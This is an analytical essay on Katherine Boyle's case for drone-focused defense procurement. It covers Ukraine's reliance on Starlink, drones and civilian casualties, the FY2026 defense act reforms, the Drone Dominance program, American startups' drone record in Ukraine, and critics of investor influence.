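The people Boyle met at the border praised Starlink for its reliability. It has held up well against jamming, but whether Ukraine can rely on it also depends on the decisions of its owner, Elon Musk. In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend the coverage, and he refused because he feared a major escalation. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this.

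Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Its sources said that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. But the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had acknowledged in February 2023 that SpaceX had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

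Governments can do the same. In March 2025 the Trump administration, which was pressing Kyiv to negotiate, suspended Ukraine's access to a US government service that distributes commercial satellite pictures. Maxar, a major supplier of the pictures, confirmed the suspension. It ended within about a week, after talks in Saudi Arabia, but Ukraine could not restore access itself. In July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's software took Starlink down around the world for two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that the service had failed along the entire front.

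The large number of Starlink satellites didn't help Ukraine in these cases, just as it didn't help the Russian soldiers who lost the service in February. The Pentagon is in a better position than Ukraine because it can write guarantees into its contracts and has legal power over an American company. An ally that relies on the same company has to trust both SpaceX and Washington. Boyle's praise for how well Starlink works under attack is justified, but it doesn't settle whether an army should depend on the service.

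### From the Donbas to the Pacific

The pilots in Jajcay's unit often sat up to 10 kilometers from their drones. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers across at its narrowest, and the American bases on Guam are more than 2,500 kilometers from Taiwan. Small FPVs might help soldiers already ashore, but they could not stop a fleet in the middle of the strait.

Christian Brose is an executive at Anduril, one of Boyle's early investments, and is among those with most to gain from the lessons of Ukraine. Yet in *America Must Prepare to Face the Foes of the Future* (Brose, 2025), an essay dated 24 July 2025, he wrote that quadcopters, FPVs, artillery and small explosive boats alone would not deter or defeat China. He thought stealth bombers and nuclear submarines would remain indispensable. He wanted to copy Ukraine's production in large numbers, but apply it to bigger weapons with a longer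 range. His example was Anduril's Barracuda, a cheap cruise missile designed to carry 100 pounds for 500 miles.

That answers the objection about distance, but the new missiles have less striking power. The LRASM, America's long-range anti-ship missile, has a warhead of about 1,000 pounds. Brose accepts that the new missiles will never match the old ones. He proposes firing the two together, which is sensible, though it is also a sales pitch for the new missiles.

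Justin Bronk, who studies air power at RUSI, went further in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* (2025). He argued that Ukraine had turned to drones partly because it lacked shells and missiles, and that it was still losing ground despite its skill with them. He added that Russian forces had become very practiced at countering small drones but would find NATO's aircraft and guided bombs much harder to stop. His point about lost ground is now weaker, because Russia lost more territory than it gained this autumn. His main point still holds, because an air force that can destroy an enemy's air defenses has options that Ukraine never had.

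Long-range drones are also wasteful. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI finding that implies about ten launches for each drone that reaches its target. But expensive weapons waste money too. The same article says that destroying a single Russian radar may take up to ten ATACMS, American ballistic missiles that cost more than a million dollars each.

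The US Marines have already bought something better than the Ukrainian model. They picked two attack drones that are far more expensive than ordinary FPVs. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues in explaining the choice that price is only one consideration, alongside how a unit will fight and stay supplied.

Buchatskiy and Honcharuk think Ukraine's sea drones would carry over best to a war over Taiwan. The Magura and Sea Baby boats cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and such a war would center on an enemy fleet, with American anti-ship missiles running out faster than factories could replace them. They say Ukraine can expect to stay ahead of Russia by innovating first, but China could match the United States' pace and also outproduce it. This objection is harder for Boyle's side to answer than distance, because longer-range drones would not slow China's innovation or production. Ukrainian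 manufacturers still buy many of their chips, motors and magnets from Chinese suppliers.

Boyle distinguishes the "Soviet war" on the ground from the technology in the air and in space, which puts her closer to these critics than to anyone who would simply ship FPVs to the Pacific. The sea drones fit her view fairly well, but they need a satellite link to reach distant targets, and Crimea showed that the link's owner can refuse access.

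### Precision and civilians

Boyle's 2024 claim that new technology lets the American military harm fewer civilians rests on the technology's precision. Mathews reported that she told the Fortune conference that if another war had to come, the aim was to fight it "in as precise a way as possible". The claim has some merit, since an FPV drone carries at most about 1.5 kilograms of explosive, its pilot can see the target, and it will usually wreck less of a street than an artillery barrage.

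In Ukraine, though, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission. Casualties from these drones rose by 120%, and they made up about a quarter of all the civilian casualties the mission recorded in 2025. The mission counts only cases it has verified, so the true numbers are probably higher.

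Many of these people were killed deliberately. A drone's camera lets a pilot pursue civilians as well as spare them. The Reset's *Drone Wars* cites a UN inquiry that found Russian drone attacks along 185 miles of the Dnipro River were part of a coordinated effort to drive Ukrainians out. According to the Institute for the Study of War, drones over the roads have also made it difficult to deliver food and medical aid to towns near the front.

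Russian conduct and the UN figures refute the broad idea that precise weapons make war gentler whoever uses them. But Russian conduct can't refute a claim about the American military, and the UN figures don't show how many people shells would have killed in the drones' place. The benefit Boyle described depends on the pilot's orders and on his ability to break off an attack. Terminal guidance weakens that ability, because he can't call back a drone that carries on after losing its signal.

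## What they want the Pentagon to buy, and the objections

Boyle wants the Pentagon to pick a few startups and buy their products in quantity. She was already arguing for this before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war has made her argument more urgent without changing it much.

### An argument older than the invasion

In January 2022 Eric Lofgren, host of the podcast Acquisition Talk, interviewed Boyle about her new practice at a16z. She told him that the procurement system rewards officers for choosing Lockheed Martin. Lofgren added that an officer who chooses a newcomer takes a risk for no reward, a complaint Smith and Ulevitch repeated in 2023.

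The Pentagon gave startups money mostly through small research grants and prototype deals, and officials liked to announce that they had invested in 2,500 companies. Boyle called that number insane. Venture capitalists call this approach "spray and pray" and consider it a beginner's mistake. She said that if the Pentagon had $100 million to spend, it should give five companies production contracts worth $20 million each instead of giving a thousand companies $100,000 each.

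Her reasoning rests on how startups raise money. A young company typically has enough cash for 18 to 24 months. Its first investors will accept a few small government awards as a sign of interest. By the third round, when the company is about three years old, investors want to see a customer buying the product, and a startup with only research money tends to die. This gap is known as the valley of death. Boyle thought that if five companies crossed it, investors would stay interested, as long as the five weren't all like SpaceX and Palantir, whose billionaire founders could afford to wait.

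She said none of this required new laws, because the procurement rules were fine. The problem, she argued, was a culture of reluctance to pick winners, and the government would have to get used to picking them because China already does so.

Lofgren asked whether rivalry with Russia and China might galvanize people. Boyle replied that at some point a test would show whether the primes' technology was good enough. Russia invaded Ukraine within weeks, but the early results didn't support her argument. Two of the American weapons Ukraine valued most in 2022, the Javelin missile and the HIMARS rocket launcher, came from primes.

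### The deadline

Boyle feared that private capital and the best software engineers would go elsewhere if new defense companies didn't get production contracts and programs of record. In a tweet in late 2021, she gave the Pentagon about two years to act. In Noahpinion's *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, an interview from the middle of 2022, she gave it 18 months, so both deadlines fell around the end of 2023. When the interviewer, the economics writer Noah Smith, brought up Ukraine, Boyle talked about procurement culture.

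Investors kept funding defense companies. Venture investors put $2.5 billion into American drone makers in the first two years of the war, according to *Glitchy, Pricey Silicon Valley Drones Forced Ukraine Back To Chinese Models* (Low, 2024), a blog post about a Wall Street Journal report. Anduril's valuation rose from $4.6 billion in June 2021 to $14 billion in August 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*, and was $30.5 billion in November 2025. a16z followed its $600 million American Dynamism fund with another of about $1.2 billion in January 2026.

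Boyle's warning was conditional, though, and some contracts arrived. By mid-2024, Skydio's drones were part of two programs of record. That year the Air Force also chose Anduril over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to help develop an uncrewed aircraft, according to Fortune (2026). But investors kept funding startups even though most had nothing comparable, so the war and the prospect of larger defense budgets may have reassured investors as much as actual orders did. Anduril is also a poor test of whether an ordinary startup can cross the valley of death, since its founder, Palmer Luckey, had already sold a virtual reality company to Facebook.

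### Five reforms and what became of them

By September 2025 Boyle no longer thought the rules were fine. In *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) complained of more than 5,000 pages of regulations and asked Congress for five changes in that year's defense authorization act. They called the existing system Soviet-style central planning. That criticism fits awkwardly with Boyle's earlier recommendation to pick winners because China does, although buying in bulk from the best supplier is not the same as central planning. The note never mentions Ukraine. Its case rests on China, which the three said was preparing to invade Taiwan as early as 2027, and on American munitions, some of which would run out within a week of fighting a comparable power.

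President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025. Going by Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, and Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, the proposals fared as follows:

| Proposal | What the act did |
|---|---|
| Buy commercial products first | Officials must research the market, with senior staff involved, before deciding that no commercial product will do |
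| Manage weapons in portfolios, so that money can move to whatever works | Created portfolio acquisition executives, who still have to work within existing budgets |
| Stop favoring companies for their past Pentagon work | Told the Pentagon to issue guidance on accepting a company's commercial record |
| Let more companies count as "nontraditional" contractors, which face less paperwork | Kept the old definition, but freed companies that meet it from several rules on costs and pricing |
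| Change the incentives of procurement staff | Ordered a review of the Pentagon's procurement university and new performance objectives for civilian staff |

a16z's *Defense Acquisition Reform* counts nearly all the core provisions on commercial buying as won, though it concedes that the law's language does not explicitly favor commercial technology. Field is more cautious, because many of the changes are guidance that the Pentagon can apply generously or hardly at all. It is also difficult to say how much a16z contributed, because much of the text came from two bills, FoRGED and SPEED, that members of Congress had introduced before the firm began its campaign.

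Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had announced overlapping changes on 7 November, which delighted Boyle. According to TBPN Digest's *Hegseth's defense acquisition reform is Christmas come early for defense tech startups* (2025), officials may now buy an off-the-shelf product that meets 85% of a requirement, and may move the money elsewhere within 60 days if the product disappoints.

### What the government has bought

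The closest match to Boyle's 2022 proposal is the Drone Dominance program, which was under way before she and her colleagues published their reforms. A law passed in 2025 set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, and the program is spending $1.1 billion over 18 months on small attack drones. The program's manager, Travis Metz, a former venture capitalist, described it at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 5 March 2026, recorded in *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

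The Pentagon holds a contest every six months and publishes in advance how many drones it will buy and at what price. For the first contest, 25 companies brought their drones to Fort Benning in Georgia, where about 100 service members flew them for two weeks, scored them and said whether they would take them to war. The winners they chose were to share orders for 30,000 drones, and a second contest in August was to lead to orders for another 50,000 or 60,000. Metz said that promising to buy whatever performed well had removed the valley of death, which is almost exactly Boyle's argument about production contracts.

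The main aim is to bring down the price. Owen West, a Pentagon adviser on the program, said the military had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone of a kind that its adversaries buy for about $500. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, expected 300,000 drones by 2027. If the full $1.1 billion buys that many, the average price will be:

$1.1 billion ÷ 300,000 ≈ $3,700

That would be about a tenth of the old price but still seven times what the adversaries pay. Ukraine now produces 300,000 drones in about eleven days.

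### How American drones did in Ukraine

Boyle's case assumes that startups make better weapons than the prime contractors, at least where software matters. In April 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that most small drones from American startups had failed to perform in combat in Ukraine. Summarizing the complaints in the Kyiv Independent, Fornusek wrote that the drones were expensive, glitchy and hard to repair, and that Russian jamming sent them off course. Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, an a16z portfolio company, told the Journal that every class of American drone had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than the alternatives. He admitted that his company's earlier model had not succeeded at the front.

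AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade attack drone, protested in *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024) that Ukraine was using thousands of the company's systems effectively. But AeroVironment is more than 50 years old, so even if it is right, its success adds little support to the case for startups.

Skydio responded with a new drone, the X10. Bry (2024), in *Statement of Adam Bry*, told a House committee that the X10 drew on two years of experience in Ukraine and resists jamming better, and that Ukraine had requested thousands. He also said that the US government had paid for most of the Skydio drones already there, so Ukraine's request is weaker evidence than an order it would pay for itself.

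Bry's account of the US Army gives Boyle more support. He told Defense News, in *Dronemaker Skydio hiring team in Ukraine amid strategy shift*, that the Army's program for small reconnaissance drones had not focused on resisting jamming, which was Ukraine's greatest need. He was putting Ukraine first where the two customers differed. Skydio lost the Army's next contest that November. But in March 2026 the Army ordered more than 2,500 of the new drones for over $52 million, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. That is roughly $21,000 each for a drone that should survive many flights.

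Anduril's record is more disputed. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024 because it kept losing contact and missing its targets. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, published the same month, reported that two Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests in Florida. Reuters' sources also said that Anduril had sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, and that they had struggled against Russian jamming. The Kyiv Independent asked five Ukrainian drone pilots and builders in late 2024, and none had seen an Anduril product at the front.

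Anduril admits the early trouble. In its reply, reported in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that it fails often because it tests constantly. It said it had kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously and had redesigned the Ghost based on soldiers' feedback. Britain's defense ministry, which arranged a later delivery of Altius drones, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Luckey claims that the Altius has destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but outsiders can't easily check this because Ukraine keeps the performance of its weapons secret.

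Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed the bad press on established contractors, telling Albergotti (2025) in *Anduril CEO* that they were "gonna fight dirty". Rivals may well have encouraged stories about crashes in Florida, but their doing so would not explain why Ukraine's security service stopped using the drone.

The failures have not hurt Anduril's business. It won its largest contract yet in March 2026, and Fortune reported that its Lattice software was set to run nearly every major American counter-drone program. Some of these products may be excellent, but the Pentagon did not need proof from the Ukrainian front before it signed, so Anduril's sales are little evidence of whether its drones worked there.

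### Feedback from the front

Boyle wanted the Pentagon to concentrate its money on about five companies. Ukraine got its drones from many small manufacturers, often in direct contact with the units that fly their products. Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian companies had made 96% of the roughly one million drones that reached the front in 2024. Five big contracts could give the United States volume, but they would not reproduce the contact between manufacturers and units, and they might weaken the kind of competition that keeps Ukrainian designs changing.

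At the March hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had just been to Odesa, said Ukrainians were revising their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon thought a contest every six months was fast. American officers in Eastern Europe had told her that nobody from their side was in Ukraine to learn from its advances. West, who had already told another senator that the Pentagon might shorten the cycle, replied that he and his colleagues felt the same urgency. Metz said he had invited the best Ukrainian companies to compete, on the understanding that they would eventually move their core manufacturing to the United States.

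Inviting them is the better part of that answer. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) likewise discussed binding defense contracts in exchange for Ukrainian expertise. A company that moves its production to America gains a rich customer, but its factory is then an ocean away from the soldiers who know what broke yesterday. Skydio and Anduril have instead put engineers in Ukraine, which is probably the closest a foreign company can get to the original system. That arrangement works only while the war lasts and Ukraine lets them in.

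### Chinese parts

Boyle concedes that American drones still depend on Chinese parts. Wicker said that China holds more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones and American models cost five to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. Shaheen said that only one company in the United States, ePropelled in New Hampshire, makes drone motors.

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio and cut off its main supply of batteries, so the company had to ration customers to one battery per drone. A military that planned to lose hundreds of thousands of drones would be far more exposed to such a cutoff, especially in a war with China.

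The government's remedy is to guarantee demand and lend money to suppliers. Metz expected several of the winners at Fort Benning to use ePropelled's motors. The 2026 act also restricts Chinese batteries, starting in 2028 for new contracts and in 2031 for existing programs, which suggests how long Congress expects the change to take. Boyle's case for attritable weapons depends on drones that are both cheap and free of Chinese parts, but until then the Pentagon has to choose one or the other.

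### Investors who gain from their own advice

Several critics object to both the advice and the people giving it. In "From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling", the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that venture capital's need for very fast growth shapes what armed forces consider normal, leading them to value speed and scale over restraint. In a 2024 paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy, Michael Brenes and William Hartung warned that private investors were pressing the Pentagon to adopt unproven technology and hiring its former officials to help. The anthropologist Roberto González, writing for Brown University's Costs of War project that year, feared that the rush would put ineffective or dangerous systems in the field.

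All three works are about defense investors or the technology industry in general, and none focuses on Boyle's reading of Ukraine. Hartung came closer in 2022 when he warned, in a remark the Kyiv Independent quoted, of a push to use the war to raise spending on things that had nothing to do with defending Ukraine. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones, told the newspaper that Skydio and Anduril were the worst offenders in putting publicity ahead of results in Ukraine. Both companies have received funding from a16z, though Acuna did not direct his complaint at Boyle.

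The firm stands to benefit. The 2026 act, for example, allows the Pentagon to sign multi-year contracts for "low-cost hypersonic strike systems", a category that suits Castelion, where Boyle is a board observer. Nothing in the public record shows that a16z got that wording into the law. The 2025 campaign was lobbying by the definition Boyle gave in 2022, when Noah Smith asked her whether venture capitalists should lobby Congress. She said then that lobbying meant pushing for a change in policy and that her firm was not doing that.

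Boyle responds to doubts about her motives by arguing that the country's survival is at stake. She told Lofgren that the matter had "nothing to do with whether Silicon Valley firms succeed or fail". In 2025 she and her colleagues wrote that production is deterrence, and that any American company able to win on merit should be free to compete. An investor's advice can be good even if she profits from it, and the prime contractors have just as much to gain from the present system. Boyle can also point to Fort Benning, where soldiers judged the drones and a company that lost could try again six months later.

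Fair competition answers only part of the objection. A contest can show which drone is best, but not whether the country needs 300,000 of them or whether the money would be better spent on artillery shells or air defense. Those decisions come first, and investors' warnings about China and the lessons of Ukraine are most likely to influence them.
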